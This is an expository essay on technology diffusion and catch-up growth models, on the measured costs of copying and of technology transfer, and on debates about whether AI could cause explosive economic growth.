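The Nelson–Phelps model produces the implausible growth rates because it assumes that a country picks up the same fraction of what it lacks each year, however little it already knows, as if everyone could learn from a public library. An alternative assumption is that people learn mainly from others nearby who have already mastered a technique. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare this with an epidemic. An infection spreads slowly at first because few people can pass it on, fastest when about half the population has it, and then more slowly again because few people are left to catch it.

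The yearly increase now depends on what the country already knows as well as on what it lacks:

yearly increase in *A* = *c* × *A* × (1 − *A*/*T*)

growth of *A* = *c* × (1 − *A*/*T*)

Mathematicians call this the logistic form. Since 1 − *A*/*T* is always less than one, a country can never grow faster than *c*, however far behind it is. With *c* at 5 per cent, a country at a tenth of the frontier grows by 4.5 per cent a year. It eventually settles at 60 per cent of the frontier, where 0.05 × (1 − 0.6) equals the frontier's growth of 2 per cent. The country needs about 107 years to go from a tenth of the frontier to a half.

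The table compares the two forms, with φ and *c* both set at 5 per cent. Yearly gains are in points, on a scale where the frontier is 100.

| Country's technology | Yearly gain, Nelson–Phelps | Growth rate, Nelson–Phelps | Yearly gain, logistic | Growth rate, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 45% | 0.45 | 4.5% |
| 25 | 3.75 | 15% | 0.94 | 3.75% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 5% | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 90 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.45 | 0.5% |

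The Nelson–Phelps and logistic models predict similar yearly gains in knowledge for countries near the frontier, but their predictions differ by a factor of ten for the countries furthest behind. In the Nelson–Phelps model, the country that knows least gains most each year. In the logistic model, that country gains very little because it has almost nobody to learn from, and countries halfway to the frontier gain most.

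The logistic form also allows a country to fall behind without limit, even while its own technology keeps improving. This happens if the frontier grows faster than *c*. It cannot happen in the Nelson–Phelps model, where a wider gap always makes the follower grow faster, until it keeps pace with the frontier.

Benhabib and Spiegel show that the difference comes down to what copying costs a country that is far behind. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's model, the cost of copying one more product falls towards zero as the gap widens, and the leader always pulls the follower along, much as in the Nelson–Phelps model. Suppose the cost is instead

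ν = *m*/(1 − *N*₂/*N*₁)

where *N*₂/*N*₁ is again the ratio of the follower's products to the leader's, and *m* is a minimum cost that schooling can lower. This gives the logistic form. A country at the very bottom still pays *m* for its next product, even if it has thousands of easy ones to choose from. The view that copying is cheap and the view that know-how must be learned differ mainly over how large that minimum is.

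### Estimates from 84 countries

Benhabib and Spiegel found earlier, in *The role of human capital in economic development* (1994), that schooling does little to explain growth when treated as one more input, like machines or hours of work, but does help explain how fast TFP grows. That supports Nelson and Phelps's idea of education as an ability to learn, but leaves open which of the two forms is right.

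To find out, they wrote the catch-up part of growth as

(*c*/*s*) × (1 − (*A*/*T*)^*s*)

which is the logistic form when *s* is 1 and the Nelson–Phelps form when *s* is −1. They added a term for a country's own inventions and let schooling raise both parts. They then estimated *s* from the TFP growth of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, using the average years of schooling of people over 25.

The main estimates of *s* are 2.3 and 3.2, with standard errors (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) of 1.4 and 1.9. When Benhabib and Spiegel use average schooling over the whole period instead of schooling in 1960, *s* is about 1.2. All of these estimates are more than two standard errors above −1, so the pure Nelson–Phelps form fits poorly. But a country can fall behind for ever only if *s* is greater than zero, and the evidence for that is weaker, because only some of the estimates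 pass even a lenient statistical test. These figures come from a preliminary draft, but the published version, Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), also favours the logistic form.

They used the same estimates to calculate how much schooling a country needed in 1960 for its productivity to gain on America's. The threshold was an average of 1.78 years, or between 1.3 and 2.75 in other versions of the model. Of the 27 countries below 1.78 years, 22 had slower TFP growth than the United States over the next 35 years. The exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria.

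The result is less striking than it looks. Benhabib and Spiegel write that 49 of the 84 countries outgrew the United States, but their own list of growth rates shows only 32. By that list, 29 of the other 56 countries, all above the threshold, also fell behind. So about four fifths of the countries with very little schooling fell behind, compared with about half of the rest. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but countries with little schooling in 1960 also differed from the others in health, climate and government.

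By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years because Americans had more schooling. Only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. If the threshold is real, most poor countries had crossed it by the time incomes began to converge. Many of them also opened their markets around then, so it's unclear from the timing whether schooling or policy caused the convergence.

Years of schooling are a rough measure of the know-how Polanyi and Hausmann had in mind, because general schooling doesn't teach people skills such as running a blast furnace. Schooling may matter because it helps people learn from those who already have these skills. A country with plenty of schools might then still learn slowly, which would fit Hausmann's example of South Africa.

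### Thresholds and investment in two newer models

Nam and Kim (2025), in *Limits of Knowledge Spillovers*, add the follower's own investment in knowledge to a Nelson–Phelps gap. Call *e* the growth in *A* that this investment produces by itself, and *g* the growth of the frontier. In the long run,

*T*/*A* = 1 + (*g* − *e*)/φ

With *g* at 2 per cent and φ at 5 per cent, a country that invests nothing settles at 71 per cent of the frontier, as before. If its own investment yields growth of 1 per cent, it settles at 83 per cent. Easier access to foreign knowledge (a higher φ) narrows the gap, but the country draws level only if its own investment yields the full 2 per cent, which requires investing in knowledge on a scale comparable to the leader's. Nam and Kim treat knowledge from abroad as free, so their model still predicts implausibly fast growth for the countries furthest behind.

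In Parello and Venturini's *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth* (2025), the threshold depends on capital instead of schooling. Firms in the follower country must pay up front to adapt foreign technology, and the cost rises with the gap in capital per worker. Adapting the technology costs more than it earns if the gap is very wide, while a narrow gap leaves too little to gain. Using data on 179 economies from 1950 to 2019, Parello and Venturini conclude that a country begins to benefit when its capital per worker reaches roughly a quarter of the American level, regardless of its schooling or research.

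In their model, capital stands in for knowledge because people learn by installing and running new equipment, so a country with more machines also has more experience. The result therefore doesn't clearly favour scarce capital over know-how as the explanation, and national data can't easily separate the machines from what people learned by using them. A fixed threshold is also hard to reconcile with China, which began growing fast in 1978, when its income per head was 2.6 per cent of America's and its capital per worker must have been far below a quarter of America's.

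### Whether know-how can be bought

Economists who blame slow catch-up on institutions or scarce capital can accept most of this and reply that firms can pay for know-how. A firm can hire foreign engineers, license a process along with the training, send its staff abroad or buy a company that already has the know-how. If few firms in poor countries do so, perhaps that is because officials or protected competitors would take the gains.

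The learning models are compatible with this reply. Benhabib and Spiegel note that *c* may depend on barriers to adoption as well as on schooling. When they add measures of geography, health and policy to their estimates, open trade is associated with TFP growth about 1.3 percentage points a year higher, and the separate effect of schooling becomes statistically uncertain. Schooling also responds to incentives, since families have more reason to pay for it where jobs reward it. Even lockout depends partly on incentives, because a firm that expected large enough profits would pay to get back in.

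Cohen and Levinthal answer that money buys only part of what a firm needs. A new engineer may know the process but won't know the plant's equipment, suppliers and habits. Cohen and Levinthal cite research that found considerable delays before new technical staff fitted in. An expert also can't help colleagues much if they lack the background to follow the explanation. Hausmann argues that the difficulty grows with the number of skills an industry needs, since a firm that hires one missing specialist may still lack twenty others.

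Both sides therefore agree that paying for know-how helps, but disagree about how much faster a country can acquire it by spending more. In the copying-cost version of the logistic model, doubling spending on copying doubles *c*. A country at a tenth of the frontier would then grow by 9 per cent a year instead of 4.5, and a reform that made such spending worthwhile could achieve this within a few years. Someone who thinks know-how is the main obstacle has to argue that extra spending soon stops helping, because the number of people who can teach is limited and a trainee on ten times the salary still needs years of practice.

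## Two views of what catch-up growth says about AI

A steelmaker that needs more furnace operators has to find someone to teach them and then wait while they practise. If an AI system had learned the job, the steelmaker could copy the system. Some researchers therefore expect AI to spread know-how, and raise output, far faster than Japan or China did. Others think these countries show how long it takes to change an economy even when everyone knows what to build.

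*The Great Inflection* is a June 2023 debate between Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, about whether AI that could do most or all human work would cause explosive growth. Such AI was well beyond any system of the time. They called growth explosive if it reached ten times the past century's rate and stayed there for at least a decade. For income per head, this means about 20 per cent a year. Given such AI, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent, though he ended by calling anything from 25 to 75 per cent reasonable. Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

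### What East Asia is evidence of

Besiroglu cited East Asia as a reason not to dismiss explosive growth. China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea all had double-digit growth while they were catching up. This precedent is weaker than it seems, because few of these periods of rapid growth lasted, and even China's best decade averaged only about half the rate Besiroglu meant by explosive. Clancy agreed that fast catch-up growth is a reason to give explosive growth some chance, but added that economists don't usually attribute catch-up growth to a sudden influx of intelligence.

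In a 2025 podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Besiroglu and his colleague Ege Erdil whether China's growth was the kind they expected from AI. Erdil replied that China had built up machines, technology and skills, but its labour force had not grown nearly as much. With AI, the workforce could grow as well, because firms can build more AI workers.

Growth accounting gives a rough idea of what this adds. If labour in the earlier example grew by 12 per cent a year instead of 3, as fast as capital, output would grow by 14 per cent instead of 8. That is a large gain, but 14 per cent is less than half of the 30 per cent that Erdil and Besiroglu discuss. They expect the rest to come from reinvestment, as a richer economy pays for more machines, AI workers and research.

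The same history also supports the opposite conclusion. Countries catching up had the easier task, since they could see which machines worked, buy many of them and hire people who had run them. Yet after 45 years of rapid growth, China was still far behind America. A frontier economy powered by AI would have to discover new technology as well as build it.

The economist Benjamin Jones points out that most of the world's people live in countries that have not managed to use the technology we already have, and that they consume 5 to 20 times less than people at the frontier, or even 100 times less. He made this point in a review of a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson had argued that growth of 30 per cent a year was plausible partly because growth had already risen tenfold once, from about 0.3 to 3 per cent. Jones objected that the ratio depends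 on a guess about the distant past. If ancient growth was 0.03 per cent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. We know with some confidence that growth rose by about 3 percentage points, but nobody has seen it rise by 30.

Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3 per cent. That seems a fair answer to anyone who calls 30 per cent impossible. But it gives little reason to expect such growth, and Davidson said he now relied on the argument less. Jones still found sustained growth of 30 per cent very hard to believe, but conceded that a limited period of it, such as a decade, was more plausible.

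### Workers that can be copied

Patel had written with Erdil and Besiroglu about companies staffed entirely by AI. In the podcast he said that people pay too much attention to how clever each AI worker would be, and too little to a company's ability to copy these workers "with all their tacit knowledge". A human firm can't copy its best engineer, and even a very good team breaks up as its members leave, age or die. In Patel's comparison with evolution, firms differ and competition selects the better ones, but a successful firm can't reproduce itself accurately. A firm run by AI could staff its second plant with copies of the AIs that run its first.

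In the learning models of Benhabib and Spiegel, a country far behind grows slowly because few people there can teach others. A trained AI system that can run as ten thousand copies would end that shortage. The first copy would still need time to learn the job, and later copies would need some time to adjust to plants with different equipment and suppliers. Erdil thinks this second delay would be short because companies already know how to take on new staff, and even in a difficult job a new worker may become productive within about six months.

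Davidson suggested in his reply to Jones that the first copy of an AI could become expert by studying what is already online, including material on law and medicine, plumbing videos, and books on mechanical engineering. Further copies could then advise human workers in real time, and could do this better if factories gave them access to private data.

Clancy doubts that this would be enough. Many jobs leave no data that a machine could learn from, so an AI system might have to learn them as slowly as a human apprentice does, because the work generates data only at that pace. Reed (2026) develops this objection in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He argues that for most jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took. Training on such material is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Programming is an exception because the text is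 the work itself, which may be why AI got good at it early.

Reed also doubts that AI companies can fill the gap with simulations, because they need some way to check whether a simulated success would work in reality. He cites SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix faults in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accepted. For commercial skills, some of the data don't exist until customers have chosen between real products. Reed concludes only that AI will need a long and expensive period of use throughout the economy to acquire these skills, not that it never will.

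Patel accepts much of this about present systems. He writes in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel 2025) that every job requires judgement and context that people pick up at work, so nobody can automate a job by building in a fixed set of skills. He expects systems that can learn in this way within a decade or two, and he expects their copies to pool what they learn. Pooling would partly answer Clancy. If a thousand copies each spent a year in a different plant, every copy would then have a thousand years of varied experience, but after only one year none of them could have seen how a furnace lining wears over ten.

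Some know-how is also spread across a whole organisation. Noah Smith, the economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, gives the example of the German firm Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith argues that nobody can steal the method, because it consists of many small tricks that different employees use, often without noticing. Chinese refiners of rare earths built up similar tricks over four decades.

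Smith thinks AI could weaken this barrier. American refiners could fit their plants with sensors and give workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do. AI would then suggest small changes, keep the ones that worked and try again. This might well speed up learning, but because the sensors would be in American plants, the Americans would be rediscovering what the Chinese refiners know rather than copying it. Their progress would still depend on how long each trial took.

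### Spare intelligence and the remaining tasks

AI will probably not learn every job at once, so both sides have to explain what happens when it can do only some tasks. Clancy uses a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose that inventing enough to raise income by 2 per cent a year requires completing every one of a great many tasks. Each year, machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks. The people who did them retrain, so every remaining task gets about 1 per cent more workers. But invention gets harder, and each task needs 1 per cent more hours than the year before. The two effects cancel, and income keeps growing by 2 per cent a year.

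Clancy thinks this describes the twentieth century quite well. Machines replaced dockers, assembly workers and human calculators, but American growth barely changed. In the model, growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or covers everything.

Besiroglu agreed, and expected automation to do both. Earlier machines each took over a small part of production, and firms had to reorganise around them. A system with human abilities could take over many tasks at once, and would make the remaining tasks more attractive to automate. If AI could do office work but not manual work, manufactured goods would become expensive relative to everything else, and investors would put their money into robots. Davidson similarly argues that once people had all the therapy and legal advice they wanted, the AI systems could move on to other valuable work, such as designing robots or extending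 life.

Clancy replied that the incentive to automate expensive work has existed for as long as wages have been rising. Companies responded to it, and research spending increased enormously, but economic growth did not accelerate. Besiroglu answered that human engineers did the automating in the past, whereas extra computing power can now do part of their work. The computing power used to train AI systems had doubled every six months over the previous decade. Clancy noted that this hadn't yet raised economic growth.

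Part of the dispute comes down to one number. Suppose AI does half of all the tasks in the economy and becomes infinitely productive at them, while the other half stay as they are. In the standard formula, output is then multiplied by

2^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. Davidson took σ to be two thirds, which he understood to be a standard value, and found that output would quadruple. Benjamin Jones had put the gain at 50 per cent. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by Timothy Taylor, reports an illustrative calculation from Charles Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future*, which appeared in the summer of 2026. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, and so supplied half of the economy's inputs, total output would rise by 19 per cent. In the table, the last two values of σ are worked backwards from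 those results.

| Estimate | Rise in output | Value of σ in the formula | Growth per year if spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 300% | 0.67 | 14.9% |
| Benjamin Jones | 50% | 0.37 | 4.1% |
| Charles Jones | 19% | 0.20 | 1.8% |

These are one-off gains, and even the largest would not sustain explosive growth unless AI kept taking over more tasks. But the formula leaves out the people whose jobs disappear. Erdil points out that they could move into the work that remains. If they could do that work well, and it needed little besides labour, their move might as much as double output again. How well displaced workers can do new jobs, such as software engineers becoming electricians, could therefore matter about as much as the value of σ.

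The Joneses draw on the history of earlier technologies. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. But as farming became more productive, food became cheap, and agriculture's share of American output fell from about half to a couple of per cent. Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Taylor concludes that AI's effect on growth will probably be modest for a decade or two.

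Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how abundant intelligence might relieve a shortage of physical labour before robots are good enough to do the work. AI would monitor manual workers through cameras and microphones and tell them how to do the job better. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could double output per worker, then triple it through better organisation. People leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would increase physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work and eventually build more robots.

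The tenfold figure is probably too high. The best firms may be ahead partly because they employ the best workers, in which case the estimate counts some of the same advantage twice. Doubling the number of workers also wouldn't double output without more machines. The estimate also assumes that AI can make average firms perform like the best ones, which is a kind of catch-up. Average firms often haven't caught up with the leaders even when they share a country, a language and a legal system. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note, and say that the pace would depend on regulation and how well people adapt.

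### Building and testing

Benjamin Jones argues that if income doubled every two and a half years, nearly all production would soon have to run on new equipment. In his example of transport, self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse. Large gains would require inventing a new way of travelling, building its stations or landing sites, and scrapping aircraft and airports long before they wore out.

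In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that growth today is not limited by intelligence. Designers improve a physical product by building it, watching it fail and changing it, and he thinks no machine will be clever enough to simulate how materials behave in the real world. The claim about simulation is too strong, because engineers already use simulations to avoid some physical tests. But the weaker claim that many tests will remain is enough for his argument.

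Erdil and Besiroglu agree with him about how technology develops. They say nobody twenty years ago had a design for the solar panel of 2025, because it came out of years of building, learning and improvements in other industries. Edison had to try many filaments to make a practical light bulb, and then build power stations and lines so people could use it. They conclude that AI needs a huge expansion of factories, experiments and supply chains, and that a large AI workforce could work on all of these at once.

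In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu proposed launching tens or hundreds of different rockets almost at once instead of waiting for each to fail before designing the next. He accepted that this would be wasteful and would keep engineers from refining each design in turn. He also thought simulation and better-planned experiments would save time. Clancy called these ideas speculative, and on the evidence the two offered, he was right.

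Davidson's reply to Jones described a route to fast growth that needs less new technology. World income was about $10,000 per head, while some people spent more than $1 million a year. Giving everyone the goods those people buy would raise income a hundredfold, and doing it in 18 years would take growth of about 30 per cent a year. Davidson thought this would not need much new infrastructure, but that is hard to believe, since rich people's spending includes large houses and a lot of travel. Jones objected instead that this would be catch-up growth, and that AI would have to overcome whatever has kept poor countries poor.

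### Institutions and organisations

Jones blamed poor governance, including insecure property rights, corruption and civil conflict, and said he had seen no argument that AI would solve these problems. Davidson replied that poor countries also lack skilled people, a shortage AI could remedy quite directly. He pointed out that skilled foreigners who move to poor countries typically earn almost as much as they would in rich ones. He reasoned that if skilled people can be that productive there, having many more of them would make those countries much richer.

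The salaries are weaker evidence than they appear. Skilled people may earn a lot in poor countries because they are scarce, and many work for foreign companies or aid agencies that pay international rates. Each of the first ten thousand AI engineers might therefore be worth far more than each of the next million. Still, Davidson is right that weak institutions don't make skill worthless.

An engineer from a leading AI company suggested that AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in developing countries. Fukuyama answers that people already know what a good water system looks like, but other obstacles stand in the way. Residents don't want higher bills, water workers fear for their jobs, shop owners object to torn-up streets, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. AI might identify all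 these obstacles and still be unable to remove them. It could reduce bills by making pipes and planning cheaper, but the gangs would remain.

The organisations that would use AI may change slowly in rich countries too. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI affects the economy only when people use it, so better models alone don't remove the obstacles. They divide the process into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with software in *AI as Normal Technology*. In the first three, a company develops a language model, the company builds a code editor around it, and individuals start to make simple apps. The last stage, adaptation, often needs legal or organisational changes that many people must agree on. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. In remarks published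 by O'Reilly, Narayanan says that adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models.

In the same December essay, Patel (2025) rejects this as an explanation of why AI has had little economic effect so far, and argues that the models lack the necessary abilities. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants start work in a new country without waiting for the economy to reorganise. AI with the same abilities could do so too. This is a good reply to the claim that every firm must redesign itself around AI, but it works less well against Narayanan and Kapoor's example, because hiring talented immigrants would not by itself replace an air traffic control system.

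Erdil considers regulation the strongest objection to explosive growth. He thinks it would not be unreasonable to give a 10 to 20 per cent chance that governments jointly slow AI enough to prevent it. But he thinks the gains would tempt at least some countries to allow wide use. Davidson argues that a single region would be enough, because others would copy it or end up as a small part of the world economy. Jones expects displaced doctors, lawyers and government workers to resist. Clancy expects regulation to be one of "a billion little bottlenecks", along with materials, data and the time things take. These could hold back growth without any one of them being decisive, as long as new ones kept appearing as AI dealt with the old.

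### The points in dispute

The disagreement between the two sides turns on six questions:

1. How much does copying cost? If followers had to spend nearly as much time and money as inventors, slow learning may explain much of the delay, and AI that learns faster could shorten it. If copying was cheap, something else held them back, and more intelligence might not help much.
2. Do copiers need the original developers? If a product and some documents are usually enough, AI could teach itself much of what existing industries know. If not, access to the right people and plants would still be scarce.
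3. Can people shorten trial and error? Running tests side by side saves time when engineers know roughly what to try. It saves much less when each design depends on how the last one failed.
4. Do institutions still bind once the know-how is there? If firms that receive good methods and training adopt them quickly, lack of skill was the main obstacle, and AI could help even badly governed countries.
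5. Can AI carry know-how? It would have to acquire skills that nobody has written down and then use them in a plant it has never seen. Copying the software guarantees neither.
6. Is the speed of past catch-up a ceiling? The answer depends on how much of the delay came from a lack of things that AI could supply.

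## How much time and money copying saves

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner estimated in 1981 that a large American company could expect to copy a rival's new product for about two thirds of what the rival had spent on it. Economists had long argued that cheap copying discourages invention, but nobody had measured what copying cost.

### Forty-eight new products

The three economists collected figures on 48 products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-eastern United States. On average, the copier spent 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took 70 per cent as long. Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that they counted everything the copier spent on research, specification, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, the start of manufacturing and marketing, and inventing around any patent. The economists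 measured time from the start of the copier's research until its version went on sale.

Copying costs varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, the copier's cost was either below 40 per cent of the innovator's or above 90 per cent. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing had. Mansfield traces many of these cases to know-how that the innovator had built up by making related products. Patents didn't disclose this know-how, and rivals couldn't easily acquire it for some time. This supports the view that know-how is an obstacle to copying, but in this sample it eliminated the copier's cost advantage for only a minority of products.

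Rivals had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the figures are the innovators' own estimates, and a company may well overestimate how hard its product is to copy. But leaving these products out would have made copying look easier than it is, since the ones nobody has copied yet are probably among the hardest to copy.

The 65 per cent also includes a good deal of spending that has nothing to do with knowledge, since a copier needs a factory and a sales campaign just as the innovator did. Suppose these made up half of the innovator's costs and the copier saved nothing on them. A total saving of 35 per cent would then mean that the copier had saved 70 per cent of the cost of research and design. In line with this, Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that much of the variation between products depended on how much of the innovator's money had gone on research.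 Whether a drug came under Food and Drug Administration rules also mattered. Because the study compared one successful product with one copy, it seems to leave out what innovators spent on projects they abandoned. Counting that spending would make copying look cheaper still.

The companies estimated that patents raised the cost of copying by a median of only 11 per cent, though the figure was about 30 per cent for prescription drugs, whose composition a rival could often work out quickly. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret. Rivals copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years of launch.

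In the earlier example based on Barro and Sala-i-Martin's model, a country that could copy everything at 65 per cent of the original cost would expand its range of products by about 3 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent at the full cost of invention. South Korea grew much faster than that. But Mansfield's copiers were established companies copying the latest products of close rivals, which the model treats as the most expensive part of the backlog to copy. Reproducing a thirty-year-old type of steel mill might cost a much smaller fraction of the original. It might also cost a larger fraction in a country with few engineers, since Mansfield's companies already had laboratories and staff who knew the field. His study can't show which of these effects is larger.

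### When the owner of the technology helps

Many followers don't have to work from a rival's product, because the company that owns the technology comes and builds the plant. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the cost of moving a manufacturing technology from a plant in one country to a plant in another, such as engineers' time, training, and losses before the new plant's early faults are fixed. Across 26 transfers, these costs averaged 19 per cent of the total project cost and ranged from 2 to 59 per cent.

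This fifth can't be compared with Mansfield's two thirds, because Mansfield divided the cost of a copy by the cost of the original invention, while Teece divided the cost of passing on know-how by the total cost of the new project, most of which went on things like buildings and equipment. Teece's figure matters because the recipients had nearly every kind of help, including working designs, manuals and the people who had run the process before. If technology were only a set of instructions, passing it on should have cost almost nothing. But four fifths of the money in an average project went on something other than passing on know-how.

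Transfers tended to cost less when the company had already installed the same technology elsewhere, when the technology was older, and when more companies used something similar. Earlier installations let engineers find faults in a design and write down the fixes, which turns some tacit knowledge into written instructions. The sample includes only transfers that companies chose to make and completed, so it can't show what happens when companies abandon a transfer midway.

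American companies also became quicker to share technology with their foreign subsidiaries. In a study that Mansfield describes, about 27 per cent of the technologies they passed to subsidiaries in developed countries in the 1960s were less than five years old, compared with about 75 per cent in 1969–78. The companies were more hesitant to send processes abroad than products, because they found it harder to tell whether a foreign company was illegally copying a process.

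### Forty years from invention to adoption

Whole countries have been much slower. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The main cause of such a long delay must be different from whatever holds up a company that copies a rival within four years. The work of copying can account for only a small part of the 45 years, unless it includes the time a country needs to train people who can begin copying.

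Countries also differ in how much they use a technology once it arrives. A country may get its first telephones early and still have few of them a century later. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separate the timing of arrival from the extent of use for 25 technologies and 139 countries, based on the curve of each technology's use over time. After allowing for national income and a general upward trend, this curve rises steeply in the years after a technology arrives and then flattens. They assume that it has the same shape everywhere. A later arrival moves the whole curve to the right, and they call the size of this shift the adoption lag. If a country makes less use of the technology however long it has had it, the curve moves down, and this shift gives the intensity of use.

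A simplified example shows how to distinguish late arrival of a technology from less intensive use. Suppose a technology's use in a country is proportional to the number of years since it arrived there. It reaches country X in 1900 and country Y in 1920, and Y uses it half as intensively as X.

| Year | Use in X | Use in Y | Y as a share of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| 1940 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
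| 2000 | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Between 1930 and 1940, use doubles in Y but rises by only a third in X. An economist could infer from these growth rates alone that Y adopted the technology later. Over the following decades, the twenty-year delay matters less and less, and Y's use gradually rises towards half of X's. It stays below X's because Y uses the technology less intensively.

Comin and Mestieri estimate the shape of each curve from the countries with the longest records, mainly the United States, Britain and France, and then fit that shape to the other countries. When they let the curvature vary by country, they could not reject a common shape in 94 per cent of cases. But the method needs data from the early part of the curve, where it bends, and only about 65 per cent of the country–technology pairs gave plausible and precise estimates.

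The lag averaged 42 years and ranged from 130 years for spinning machines to 6 for the internet. The next table gives the values the trend lines imply. "Western" follows the historian Angus Maddison's grouping, which includes Japan. The last column compares other countries with the Western average.

| Year of invention | Lag, Western countries | Lag, other countries | Intensity in other countries |
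|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

The extra wait outside the West shrank from about four decades to a few years, while the gap in use widened. The economists use their model to convert the downward shift into a measure of productivity, so an intensity of 25 per cent doesn't mean a quarter as many machines. The trend in intensity is loose, since the year of invention explains only 11 per cent of the variation outside the West. Averaged over all countries, intensity was lower for cars (27 per cent) than for personal computers (55 per cent), although computers came much later.

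A growth model that includes both trends reproduces about three quarters of the increase in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. The slow arrival of technology caused much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use caused much of it in the twentieth.

The shrinking lag is better evidence on access to knowledge. By the late twentieth century, new technologies reached poor countries within a few years of reaching rich ones, so it is hard to argue that these countries stayed poor because they hadn't heard of the technologies or couldn't get them. But the lag is counted from the date of invention, when a technology may not be worth using anywhere, so it doesn't measure how long copying takes. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extends the work to 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 56 years for solar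 power, counted from the first silicon cell in 1954. For most of that time, solar power was too expensive to compete with other electricity, so better access to the design would not have helped much.

Low intensity is harder to interpret. Comin and Mestieri list taxes, interest groups, scarce credit and missing roads as possible causes, but take no position on which matter most. Another possible cause, in line with Hausmann's argument, is that a country may have one modern factory but no way to spread its know-how to a hundred others. Poverty itself could also lower intensity if people buy cars only above a certain income. Comin and Mestieri checked for this by letting demand rise faster or slower than income, and their estimates of intensity stayed fairly close to the originals, with a correlation of 0.87.

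Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries rank in a very similar order from one technology to the next. If the main obstacle were secrets specific to each technology, a country might rank high in railways and low in telephones. The similar rankings suggest that the main obstacle is something that affects a whole country, perhaps its institutions or general level of skills.

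New techniques take time to spread even within one country. Mansfield found that in coal mining, steel, railways and brewing, it generally took more than ten years after an important new technique was first used commercially for all the major American companies to start using it. These companies had capital and engineers, and operated under the same laws. By comparison, a lag of 14 years for a whole country looks quite short.

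Fink and colleagues see signs that the gap in use is closing too. Among technologies invented before 1990, developing countries' intensity of use falls by 0.29 per cent with each later year of invention, while among those invented since, it rises by 1.2 per cent. But the newer group consists of only three generations of mobile network, and the data measure how many people live within reach of a signal, so a village with 4G coverage and no smartphones would count in full. For the internet, where the data go beyond coverage, average intensity was still only 44 per cent.

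### How soon would someone else have invented it?

To know what copying saves, we also need to know how long a follower would have taken with nothing to copy. Nobody can observe this directly, and the closest evidence comes from cases where people independently made the same discovery. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 of them. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventions come once the knowledge they depend on is in place, and that particular geniuses matter less than people think.

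Robert Merton, another sociologist, later examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. He thought even these counts understate how common multiple discovery is, because many researchers drop a project when they read that someone else has finished it. Their work goes unrecorded, and the discovery is credited to one person.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed that Merton's numbers look like the result of chance. Imagine a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching for one of a thousand apples. On average, 368 apples are touched by nobody, 368 by one person, 184 by two and 61 by three. If discoveries worked this way, and any one inventor had not made an invention, there would have been a 63 per cent chance that somebody else would have made it. This estimate is fragile because Merton's list contains no single discoveries,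 so the fit rests on the pairs and larger groups alone. Some inventions are also easier than others. If the pairs mostly come from the easy ones, a typical hard invention would have had a smaller chance of a second inventor.

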